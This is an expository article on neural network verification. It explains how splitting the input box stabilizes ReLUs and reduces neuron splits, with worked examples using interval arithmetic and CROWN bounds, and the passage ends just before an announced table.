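# How input splits stabilize ReLUs and reduce the need for neuron splits in neural network verification

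## ReLU networks, unstable neurons and the two kinds of split

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. For example, the condition might be that a collision-avoidance network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, or that an image classifier keeps its label when every pixel changes slightly. Most verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, work on networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU is the function $\max(0, z)$, where $z$, the pre-activation, is the weighted sum that enters a neuron. When a verifier cannot prove or disprove the condition in one pass, it divides the problem by either splitting the set of inputs or fixing whether a chosen ReLU is on or off. Fewer ReLUs can switch between on and off over a smaller set of inputs, so splitting the inputs can reduce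 the number of ReLUs the verifier has to fix individually.

### The verification problem

The set of inputs is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input dimension. The half-width $r_j$ is half the distance between the limits in dimension $j$. For an image classifier, the box might be centred on a particular image, with the same small half-width for every pixel.

The standard verification problem is to show that $F(x) > 0$ for all $x$ in a box $B$, where $F(x)$ is a single number computed from the input (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). A condition that a weighted sum of the network's outputs exceeds $b$ fits this form, because one extra layer can compute the sum and subtract $b$. Conditions joined by "and" or "or" also fit, but need a few more layers (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020, *Branch and Bound for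 Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*). The property holds if the minimum of $F$ over the box is positive. An input in the box with $F(x) \le 0$ is a counterexample.

Finding that minimum is hard in general. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network.

### Why the ReLUs cause the difficulty

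Everything in such a network except the ReLUs is linear (strictly, linear plus a constant). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, each one either returns zero or passes $z$ through unchanged, so the whole network becomes a single linear function. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) writes the slope of that function as a product of the weight matrices with on/off matrices between them. Minimising a linear function over a region with flat sides is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. But different inputs in the box produce different activation patterns, meaning different combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

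A network with two inputs and two ReLUs, which *Learning to Split* (2025) uses as its running example, is small enough to work through by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Suppose both inputs range from −1 to 1 and we want to prove that $f$ stays below 1.25, so $F = 1.25 - f$. Each of the four activation patterns has its own region of the box and its own linear formula.

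| ReLU of $2x_1$ | ReLU of $x_1 - x_2$ | Region | $f$ there | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_1 \ge x_2$ | $-x_1 - x_2$ | 1 |
| active | inactive | $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_1 \le x_2$ | $-2x_1$ | 0 |
| inactive | active | $x_1 \le 0$, $x_1 \ge x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | $x_1 \le 0$, $x_1 \le x_2$ | 0 | 0 |

The largest value of $f$ is 1, so the property is true. Checking every pattern works here because there are only four, but $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ patterns.

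### Stable and unstable ReLUs

Many ReLUs are either always active or always inactive on a given input box, and a verifier can identify many of these with little computation by using bound propagation. Starting from the limits of the input box, it computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on every pre-activation, layer by layer. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) classifies ReLUs by these bounds. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU is always active on the box, and if $u \le 0$, it is always inactive. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear without losing precision. If $l < 0 < u$, the ReLU is unstable.

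Their experiments on classifiers of handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1, suggest that verification time depends much more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total number. Two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each were trained differently. One had 121 unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image; the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network, with ten times as many ReLUs (48,064), had 312 unstable ones and took 46 seconds. But a network with 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. Verification time also depended on how many wrong labels the bounds could rule out at the start, and for that network they ruled out none.

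A ReLU is classed as unstable based on its computed bounds, which can be too wide. Some unstable ReLUs do switch between active and inactive within the box. In the example, $x_1 - x_2$ is positive at some points and negative at others, so tighter bounds cannot make that ReLU stable. Others are classed as unstable only because their bounds are loose. Suppose a further ReLU receives $f - 1.25$ as its pre-activation. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, bounds each incoming term separately. It puts $-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$ between −2 and 0 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ between 0 and 2, so it bounds $f - 1.25$ by −3.25 and 0.75, and the new ReLU counts as unstable. But $f$ never exceeds 1, so the true upper limit is −0.25 and the ReLU is inactive on the whole box. The computed upper bound is too high because the two terms share the input $x_1$ and cannot both reach their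 maximum at the same point.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore label their columns "possibly unstable" and "provably" active or inactive. They also note that interval arithmetic gives the best possible bounds in the first layer, because the inputs vary independently. Spurious instability thus starts in the second layer. A verifier can remove it by using a tighter bounding method on the same input box, but a ReLU that really switches between active and inactive within the box stays unstable until the verifier splits the problem.

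### Replacing an unstable ReLU by straight lines

To bound a network that still has unstable ReLUs, a verifier encloses each of them between linear functions. This is the linear relaxation. For $l < 0 < u$,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier can choose any slope $\alpha$ in $[0, 1]$. Keeping both extreme lower lines, $0$ and $z$, gives a triangle, the tightest of the three relaxations that Lu and Kumar (2019) compare in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*. It is also the slowest, because it needs a linear-programming solver, while the other two have closed formulas. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at $z = 0$, where the gap is $-ul/(u - l)$. This gap vanishes as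 either bound approaches zero, so a ReLU whose input range barely crosses zero loosens the final bound only slightly.

In the example, both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2. The relaxation gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$ and, with $\alpha = 1/4$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) \ge x_1/2$. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives $f \le 1 - x_2/2$, which is at most 1.5. This is closer to the true maximum of 1 than the interval arithmetic bound of 2, but it is not below 1.25, so the property remains undecided.

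Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is an exact alternative. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and constrain the ReLU's output $y$ by $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$, $y \le ua$ and $y \le z - l(1 - a)$. The ReLU is inactive when $a = 0$ and active when $a = 1$. A general-purpose solver then branches on these variables. If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle.

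### Branch and bound, and the two ways to split

Specialised verifiers do the branching themselves. Bunel and colleagues showed that several seemingly different methods, including Reluplex, are versions of the same search, branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes each subproblem as a set of inputs paired with a list of ReLUs whose states the search has already fixed. The search starts with the full input box and an empty list, then repeats three steps.

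1. Bound: compute a lower bound on $F$ over a subproblem.
2. Decide: if the bound is positive, discard the subproblem as proved; if some input in it gives $F(x) \le 0$, stop, because the property is false.
3. Split: otherwise divide the subproblem and put the parts back in the queue.

The property is proved when the queue is empty. The bounds need not be tight as long as they are quick to compute. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, can bound tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

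An input split cuts the box in two, usually at the middle of one dimension. Both parts are again boxes, so the verifier can rerun the same bound propagation on each and update the bounds in every layer. The split does not guarantee that any particular ReLU becomes stable. Cutting the example at $x_1 = 0$ stabilizes the ReLU of $2x_1$ in both halves, inactive on the left and active on the right, but the ReLU of $x_1 - x_2$ stays unstable in both. The relaxation now gives $f \le 1$ on the left, which is enough for the proof, but only $f \le 4/3$ on the right. Cutting the right half again at $x_2 = 0$ lowers the bounds to 1 and 0.5 and completes the proof with two input splits and three boxes.

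A neuron split picks one unstable ReLU and makes two cases, one with $z \ge 0$ and one with $z \le 0$. In each case that ReLU is exactly linear and needs no relaxation. One split on the ReLU of $x_1 - x_2$ settles the example, because $f$ is at most 1 in the active case and at most 0 in the inactive one. A neuron split can also stabilize other ReLUs by tightening their bounds. In their tests on aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs stabilized all the rest.

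The drawback of a neuron split is that the input region it leaves is a box only in special cases. The condition $x_1 \ge x_2$ cuts the square along its diagonal and leaves a triangle. For a ReLU deeper in the network, the region's border bends wherever an earlier ReLU switches. The ReLU of $2x_1$ is an exception because it depends on a single input, so splitting on it is the same as cutting the box at $x_1 = 0$. Plain bound propagation starts from a box and treats each neuron separately, so it cannot exploit the extra constraint, as Akinwande and colleagues point out. β-CROWN takes the constraint into account by adding an adjustable multiplier for each split ReLU to the bound calculation. In favour of input splits, Bunel and colleagues also note that a neuron split may not improve the bounds in layers before the ReLU it fixes.

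### Five inputs or thousands

Whether splitting the input box is practical depends heavily on the number of input dimensions. The standard low-dimensional test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to Katz and colleagues, the system originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concerns for certified avionics, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that fit in 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in total, and five outputs that score the possible advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), with the lowest score being the best. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise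 "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead.

These networks are still regularly used as benchmarks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 186 ACAS Xu problems alongside image classifiers with 784, 3,072, 9,408 and roughly 150,000 inputs. Halving every dimension of an ACAS Xu box once produces 32 smaller boxes, while doing the same for a 784-pixel image would produce $2^{784}$. Competition entrants choose their splits accordingly. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, while CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both together.

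Input splits can reduce the need for neuron splits, because the search no longer has to split a ReLU once it becomes stable. Tjeng and colleagues suggested that input splits could be particularly useful when they tighten the bounds enough to substantially reduce the number of unstable ReLUs in each half. Li and colleagues also expect that partitioning the input box makes ReLUs much more likely to become stable.

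## How a narrower input box fixes a ReLU

### The range of a first-layer neuron

The effect of box width is easiest to calculate in the first layer, where each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs themselves. Take a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, so that $z = w \cdot x + b$, and a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r_j$. Every input in the box has the form $x_j = c_j + t_j$, with $t_j$ between $-r_j$ and $r_j$, so

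$$z = w \cdot c + b + \sum_j w_j t_j.$$

The part before the sum is the pre-activation at the centre of the box. Each term $w_j t_j$ varies between $-|w_j| r_j$ and $|w_j| r_j$. Because the inputs vary independently, one corner of the box makes every term as small as possible, and the opposite corner makes every term as large as possible. The exact range of $z$ is therefore

$$w \cdot c + b - \sum_j |w_j| r_j \;\le\; z \;\le\; w \cdot c + b + \sum_j |w_j| r_j,$$

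and the ReLU is stable when this range does not cross zero:

$$|w \cdot c + b| \;\ge\; \sum_j |w_j| r_j.$$

The left side depends on the box's position and the right side on its width. A stable ReLU is active if $w \cdot c + b$ is positive and inactive if it is negative.

Halving the box along dimension $j$ moves its centre by $r_j/2$, up in one half and down in the other, and reduces the half-width from $r_j$ to $r_j/2$. The pre-activation at the centre therefore shifts by $|w_j| r_j/2$, and the sum on the right shrinks by the same amount. So one end of the pre-activation range stays where it was, and the other moves inwards by $|w_j| r_j$.

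Suppose a first-layer ReLU is unstable, with $l < 0 < u$, and we cut the range of $x_j$ in half. In one half the lower bound rises to $l + |w_j| r_j$, and in the other the upper bound falls to $u - |w_j| r_j$. The cut therefore stabilizes the ReLU in at least one half exactly when $|w_j| r_j$ is at least the smaller of $-l$ and $u$. Stabilizing it in both halves requires $|w_j| r_j$ to be at least the larger of the two. Since $-l$ and $u$ add up to $2\sum_k |w_k| r_k$, this can happen only if $x_j$ is the only input that affects the neuron and the ReLU switches exactly at the cut. In every other case, the ReLU stays unstable in at least one half.

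α,β-CROWN uses a similar product to choose which dimension to cut. Its simplest rule halves the longest side of the box. In practice, Li and colleagues often prefer to halve the dimension with the largest value of $|a_j|$ times the side length, where $a_j$ is the coefficient of $x_j$ in a linear lower bound on $F$. That rule aims to improve the final bound, so it does not necessarily pick the cut that stabilizes the most ReLUs.

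### Four neurons on a square

Consider four first-layer neurons on the box where $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range from −1 to 1:

$$z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5, \quad z_2 = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1.5, \quad z_3 = 0.25x_1 + x_2, \quad z_4 = 3x_1.$$

For $z_1$, the pre-activation at the centre is 1.5 and the sum is $2 + 1 = 3$, so the range runs from −1.5 to 4.5. The table gives every range before and after splitting the box in half along either dimension. Unlabelled ranges belong to unstable ReLUs.

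| | Whole box | $x_1 \le 0$ | $x_1 \ge 0$ | $x_2 \le 0$ | $x_2 \ge 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | −1.5 to 4.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 (active) | −1.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 to 4.5 |
| $z_2$ | −4.5 to 1.5 | −4.5 to −0.5 (inactive) | −2.5 to 1.5 | −3.5 to 1.5 | −4.5 to 0.5 |
| $z_3$ | −1.25 to 1.25 | −1.25 to 1 | −1 to 1.25 | −1.25 to 0.25 | −0.25 to 1.25 |
| $z_4$ | −3 to 3 | −3 to 0 (inactive) | 0 to 3 (active) | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
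| Unstable ReLUs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

All four ReLUs are unstable on the whole box. Halving $x_1$ leaves two unstable in each half, while halving $x_2$ leaves all four unstable in both. The longest-side rule would rank these cuts equally because the two sides of the box have the same length, but the weights make their effects different. Halving $x_1$ moves one end of the range by 2 for $z_1$ and $z_2$, which is more than the 1.5 required to stabilize each of them. Halving $x_2$ moves it by 1, which is too little.

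The same result is visible in a drawing of the square. Each ReLU switches along the line where its pre-activation is zero, and it is unstable on any box whose interior that line crosses. The line for $z_1$ runs from $(-1, 0.5)$ to $(-0.25, -1)$, entirely in the left half, so its ReLU is stable on the right half. The line for $z_2$ lies entirely in the right half, so its ReLU is stable on the left. The line for $z_4$ is the cut $x_1 = 0$ itself, so its ReLU, unlike the others, is stable on both halves. The line for $z_3$ is nearly horizontal and passes through the centre of the square, so it crosses both halves whichever dimension the verifier cuts.

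The cut in $x_2$ still helps somewhat, because it narrows the range of $z_3$ to −1.25 to 0.25 in one half and −0.25 to 1.25 in the other. The largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line, $-ul/(u-l)$, falls from 0.625 to about 0.21 in both halves. This smaller gap can tighten the bounds in every later layer, but it does not show up in a count of stable ReLUs.

### From the first layer to later layers

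A neuron in a later layer receives the outputs of earlier ReLUs, and a narrower box can tighten its bounds in several ways. The inputs have less room to vary. Earlier ReLUs that have become stable are exactly linear, so they add no relaxation error. Those that are still unstable have tighter bounds, and so usually a tighter relaxation. Together, these effects can move the later neuron's bounds to one side of zero, which makes its ReLU linear too and helps the layer after it. *Fast and Complete*, a 2020 paper on running bound propagation in parallel, notes that in linear programming, too, tighter bounds on the hidden neurons give a tighter bound on the output.

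How far this cascade reaches depends on how the verifier computes the bounds. Interval arithmetic bounds each incoming term separately and keeps only a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ for each neuron. It applies the ReLU to both bounds, so $[l, u]$ becomes $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$ (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*).

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The best-known versions are CROWN and DeepPoly, which auto_LiRPA, a software library for computing such bounds, lists together as one backward method. To find a lower bound for a neuron, the verifier works in this order:

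1. Write the neuron as a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs in the layer before it.
2. Replace each ReLU output by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. Stable ReLUs need no replacement.
3. Write the pre-activations in the result as weighted sums of the layer before, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. Evaluate the resulting linear function on the box with the first-layer range formula.

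The procedure for an upper bound is the same, except that the lines in step 2 are swapped. The verifier needs bounds on the earlier neurons before it can draw their lines, so it usually runs the procedure for each hidden layer in turn. Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for one backward run to that needed for a gradient.

To compare the two methods, add a second-layer neuron to the example. Write $h_i = \max(0, z_i)$ for the output of each first-layer ReLU, and let

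$$z_5 = h_1 - h_4 + 1.$$

For unstable ReLUs, CROWN uses the upper line given earlier, and a lower line with slope 0 if $|l| \ge u$ and slope 1 otherwise. On the whole box, the lower bound for $z_5$ therefore uses $h_1 \ge z_1$ and $h_4 \le (z_4 + 3)/2$. Substituting the inputs gives

$$z_5 \;\ge\; (2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5) - (1.5x_1 + 1.5) + 1 \;=\; 0.5x_1 + x_2 + 1,$$

which is at least −0.5. The other entries in this table follow in the same way.

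| Box | True range of $z_5$ | Interval arithmetic | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 0.5 to 3.5 | −2 to 5.5 | −0.5 to 5.5 |
| $x_1 \le 0$ | 1 to 3.5 | 1 to 3.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 |
| $x_1 \ge 0$ | 0.5 to 3.5 | −1.5 to 5.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

The ReLU of $z_5$ is active on the whole box, but neither method can prove it there. Even the best lower slope for $h_1$, 3/4, raises CROWN's lower bound only to −0.125, which is still negative. After the cut in $x_1$, each method proves the ReLU active in a different half.

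In the right half, both $h_1$ and $h_4$ are linear, and $z_5$ simplifies to $-x_1 + x_2 + 2.5$. CROWN derives this formula and gets the exact range. For its lower bound, interval arithmetic combines the smallest value of $h_1$, which occurs only at $x_1 = 0$, with the largest value of $h_4$, which occurs only at $x_1 = 1$. No input satisfies both, so the bound is 2 too low.

In the left half, $h_4$ is always zero, so only the relaxation of $h_1$ matters. Interval arithmetic gets $z_5 \ge 1$ because a ReLU's output is never negative. CROWN uses $z_1$ as the lower bound on $h_1$. Since $z_1$ falls to −1.5 at one corner, CROWN gets only $z_5 \ge -0.5$. A lower bound with any slope from 0 to 2/3 would have proved the ReLU active. This is one reason some verifiers adjust the slopes by gradient descent, a refinement known as α-CROWN.

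In larger networks, the error that interval arithmetic makes in the right half usually matters much more. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, compared output ranges on six networks. Unlike CROWN, their best linear method gives each neuron a single linear function and adds a new error variable at each unstable ReLU. For input intervals of width 0.02, the average output width on a network with three layers of 50 neurons was 4.70 with interval arithmetic and 0.62 with the linear method. On a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the widths were 1,089 and 1.20. For this larger network, the linear method took about 0.09 seconds on an ordinary processor, and interval arithmetic took 0.06. These figures are output widths rather than counts of stable ReLUs, but ranges hundreds of times too wide are likely to cross zero even where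 the true ranges do not.

The choice of lines also affects how tight a linear method's bounds are. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN as a greedy way to solve the linear-programming relaxation without a solver. The older Fast-Lin gives the upper and lower lines of a ReLU the same slope, while CROWN allows different ones. The same paper describes CROWN and DeepPoly as giving tighter verification results than Fast-Lin, and interval arithmetic as looser still but needing much less computation. This ranking holds for typical results on whole networks, but it can be wrong for a particular neuron, as the left half of the example shows.

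### When a smaller box gives looser bounds

Shrinking the input box cannot widen a neuron's true range, because the smaller box contains no new inputs. It cannot widen the neuron's interval bounds either. If every input range to a weighted sum or a ReLU lies inside the old one, so does the output range, and this holds layer by layer through the whole network. Boetius and colleagues call this property inclusion isotonicity and show that CROWN lacks it.

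Narrowing the input range can loosen CROWN's lower bound, even for a single ReLU. If the input ranges from −3 to 2, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0, and the lower bound on the output is 0. If the range shrinks to −1 to 2, the positive side becomes the longer one, so CROWN switches to slope 1 and the lower bound falls to −1. For an input range from $l$ to $u$, slope 0 leaves an area of $u^2/2$ between the line and the ReLU, while slope 1 leaves $l^2/2$. CROWN always uses the slope that leaves the smaller area, which is sensible on average but can be a poor choice for the lowest point.

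The same thing happens in the four-neuron network. Let $z_6 = h_3 + 0.5$. On the whole box, $z_3$ ranges from −1.25 to 1.25, so CROWN uses slope 0, gets $z_6 \ge 0.5$ and classes the ReLU of $z_6$ as active. In the right half, $z_3$ ranges from −1 to 1.25, so CROWN uses slope 1, gets $z_6 \ge -0.5$ and classes the same ReLU as unstable. The ReLU is still active there, because the right half is part of the whole box. A verifier that replaced the old bounds with the new ones could therefore split a ReLU that it had already shown to be active.

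A proof in the appendix of *PREMAP* (2024), a paper on approximating the set of inputs that lead to a given output, seems to rule this out, but one of its steps fails. According to the proof, both linear bounds get tighter on a smaller region, because tighter pre-activation bounds can make an unstable ReLU stable but never the reverse. The ReLU of $z_6$ does not contradict the claim about stability, because its pre-activation bounds got looser. The mistake is to infer tighter lines from tighter pre-activation bounds. The upper line always moves closer to the ReLU, but the lower line can move away if the verifier chooses a new slope. If each ReLU that remains unstable keeps its old lower slope, the argument works and the bounds cannot get looser.

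The triangle relaxation avoids the problem because it keeps both extreme lower lines, so there is no slope to choose. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) proves that dividing the input set never loosens the resulting linear-programming bound. The proof shows that, for a network with one hidden layer, the relaxed set for each part lies inside the relaxed set for the whole. According to the paper, the result generalizes to deeper networks.

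For CROWN, any such loss is temporary if the verifier keeps splitting. Boetius and colleagues compare CROWN with a cruder interval rule that passes a negative lower bound through an unstable ReLU unchanged, instead of raising it to zero. The cruder rule's bounds never widen on a smaller box, and their width is at most a constant times the width of the box. CROWN's bounds always lie inside them, so they also converge to the true value as the box shrinks. Boetius and colleagues also quote a standard result for interval arithmetic. If a verifier cuts every dimension into $M$ equal parts and combines the bounds, the combined range is at most $2Lw/M$ wider than the true one, where $w$ is the longest side of the original box and $L$ is a constant for the network.

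If a neuron's pre-activation is nonzero at an input, its ReLU is therefore stable on every sufficiently small box around that input. Only a ReLU that switches inside the box or on its edge can stay unstable however small the box becomes. The result does not specify how small the box must be, and $L$ can be very large in a deep network.

### Keeping the better bound

The verifier can prevent the loss by keeping the larger of the parent's and child's lower bounds and the smaller of their upper bounds. This works because a bound that holds on a box also holds on every part of it. For $z_6$ in the right half, the old lower bound of 0.5 replaces the new one of −0.5, so the ReLU remains active.

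The verifier in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) combines the remembered bounds with the new ones at each ReLU before drawing the lines, so the later layers benefit as well. This step is especially important there because the verifier can also cut the input box at an angle. It then encloses each piece in a tilted box, which may extend beyond the original one. In the paper's worked example, an input ranges from 0 to 1, but the tilted box widens that range to −0.5 to 1. The remembered lower bound of 0 keeps the ReLU that receives this input active, and the proof succeeds after one split into two subproblems.

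A verifier can also compute bounds with two methods on the same box and keep the tighter ones. That would prove $z_5$ active in both halves of the example. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes two verifiers that do this layer by layer. The older one, BaBSR, uses interval arithmetic and a method by Wong and Kolter, and the newer one, BaDNB, uses Wong and Kolter's method and CROWN. If the verifier adjusts slopes by gradient descent, a third option is to start each child from its parent's slopes and keep the best bound found. The child's bound then can't be looser than its parent's, for the same reason as when the slopes stay fixed.

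All of this assumes that the verifier recomputes the hidden neurons' bounds after a split, which can be slow. BaBSR updates them after each neuron split, whereas BaDNB computes them only once, at the start of the search, so that it can process more subproblems. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster alternative, in which the verifier stores the linear functions from an earlier run and evaluates them again on the smaller box with the range formula. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, a full recalculation could take 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored functions took 0.3 seconds.

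Stored functions cannot give looser bounds on a smaller box, because the functions do not change. But they still contain the old relaxations, including those of ReLUs that have since become stable. In the example, the stored lower function for $z_5$ is $0.5x_1 + x_2 + 1$. Its minimum on the right half is 0, which is just enough to prove the ReLU active. The stored upper function still gives an upper bound of 5.5 there, while a full recalculation gives the exact range of 0.5 to 3.5. On the left half, the stored lower bound remains −0.5, and the ReLU stays unstable unless the verifier also uses interval arithmetic.

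## How the number of unstable ReLUs changes with box width

### The expected count in the first layer

The range formula decides whether one first-layer ReLU is stable on one particular box. To estimate how many ReLUs are unstable on a typical box of a given size, treat the pre-activation at the centre, $w \cdot c + b$, as a random quantity with probability density $p$. The ReLU is unstable when this value is closer to zero than $s = \sum_j |w_j| r_j$, so

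$$P(\text{unstable}) = \int_{-s}^{s} p(t)\,dt \;\approx\; 2\,p(0) \sum_j |w_j| r_j.$$

The approximation holds for small boxes, where $p$ hardly changes between $-s$ and $s$. Adding these probabilities over all first-layer neurons gives the expected number of unstable ReLUs. This number is proportional to the width of the box, so halving every half-width halves the expected count.

To check this on the four-neuron example, let the box have half-width $r$ in both dimensions, and let its centre be uniformly distributed over the square. Then $z_4 = 3x_1$ is uniformly distributed between −3 and 3, so $p(0) = 1/6$. Since $s = 3r$, this ReLU is unstable with probability $2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 3r = r$. The same calculation gives $1.125r$ for each of $z_1$ and $z_2$, and $1.25r$ for $z_3$. The expected number of unstable ReLUs is therefore $4.5r$, which is 0.45 at $r = 0.1$ and 0.225 at $r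 = 0.05$.

The count grows more slowly on wide boxes because many ReLUs are already unstable. If the pre-activation at the centre follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact probability and the approximation are both 8% at $s = 0.1\sigma$. At $s = \sigma$, the exact value is 68% and the approximation is 80%. At $s = 2\sigma$, the exact value is 95% and the approximation is an impossible 160%. Halving every side of the box at $s = 2\sigma$ would therefore lower the unstable share only from 95% to 68%. The first splits of a very wide box stabilize a smaller proportion of the unstable ReLUs than later splits do.

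A single input split reduces $s$ by only $|w_j| r_j/2$. On small boxes, the chance that the ReLU is unstable, averaged over the two halves, therefore falls by a fraction $|w_j| r_j / (2s)$. If five inputs contribute equally to $s$, one split reduces the expected number of unstable ReLUs by 10%.

### How densely the switching surfaces lie

ReLUs in deeper layers also switch along surfaces in the input space. The surfaces of all the ReLUs divide the inputs into linear regions, and the network is a single linear function on each region. If a box lies inside one region, generally no ReLU switches within it.

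*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, defines a density for the boundaries between linear regions. With two inputs, it is the length of boundary per unit of area, and with $d$ inputs, it is the $(d-1)$-dimensional volume of boundary per unit of $d$-dimensional volume. For randomly initialized networks, they proved that the average density lies between two constant multiples of the number of neurons. The distance from a typical point to the nearest boundary lies between two constant multiples of the inverse of that number. According to *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023), the constants were close to 1 throughout training in their experiments.

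This density extends the expected-count formula to deeper layers. If a small piece of boundary has unit normal $n$, the box's width in that direction is $2\sum_j |n_j| r_j$. The box crosses the boundary when its centre lies in a band of that width around the boundary. The expected number of ReLUs that switch inside a small box is therefore about the boundary density times this width, averaged over the boundary's directions. For a single first-layer neuron, this again gives $2p(0)\sum_j |w_j| r_j$.

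For small boxes, the true number of unstable ReLUs in every layer is thus proportional to box width. Because the density grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the expected share of ReLUs that switch inside a given small box should depend little on network size.

The distance result gives a rough estimate of how many input splits a verifier would need to stabilize every ReLU. In a network with 300 ReLUs and a constant of 1, a typical point is about 0.003 from the nearest boundary. With five inputs, a box around that point is guaranteed to avoid the boundary only if its half-width is below about 0.0015. Starting from a half-width of 0.5, this takes nine halvings of each dimension, or 45 successive splits. Covering the whole input range would take about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ such boxes, so input splits can usually only reduce the number of unstable ReLUs.

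Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, also bounded the average number of activation patterns in a randomly initialized network. Their bound is the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, whatever the depth. For a network the size of ACAS Xu's, it is $300^5$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$, compared with $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, conceivable patterns. In their experiments, the bound was tight both at initialization and during training, even on memorization tasks that should have maximized the number of patterns.

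The bound is useful only when there are few inputs. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 4,804 ReLUs, $4{,}804^{784}$ is far larger than $2^{4{,}804}$, the number of on/off combinations of the ReLUs, so the bound doesn't exclude any of them.

### Why computed counts rise faster in deeper layers

These results describe ReLUs that really switch. In deeper layers, the verifier's computed count can be much larger.

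With interval arithmetic, the excess builds up from layer to layer. For example, a network might have $n$ ReLUs per layer, half of them active, and independent random weights with variance $2/n$, a common choice for initial weights. On a tiny box, the true ranges of the pre-activations stay about equally wide from layer to layer, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Interval arithmetic adds their absolute values, so its ranges grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/\pi}$ per layer. With 50 ReLUs per layer, this factor is about 4, which makes the ranges in the sixth layer about 1,000 times too wide.

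Narrowing the box shrinks both the true ranges and the ranges computed by interval arithmetic, but on small boxes their ratio stays the same. In this random network, interval arithmetic would need a box about 1,000 times narrower to stabilize as many sixth-layer ReLUs as exact bounds would.

In linear bound propagation, by contrast, all the error comes from unstable ReLUs. As a small box widens, the number of unstable ReLUs in the earlier layers grows in proportion to the width, and so does the typical gap between each of these ReLUs and the lines that enclose it. The total error therefore grows roughly with the square of the width. In deeper layers, this error adds to the true range, so the computed count of unstable ReLUs rises faster than the width. Shrinking the box reduces the error faster than it narrows the true range.

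A tighter bounding method can remove some of the excess without any split. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example network with two inputs and two layers of two ReLUs. The first bounding step gives one second-layer pre-activation a range of [−0.16, 0.9]. Linear programming on the same input box raises the lower bound to 0, so its ReLU is active. The other second-layer pre-activation's range narrows from [−0.42, 0.16] to [−0.3, 0.09], and its ReLU stays unstable.

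*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) measured the excess in each layer of a classifier for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The table gives the average number of unstable ReLUs over all 10,000 test images.

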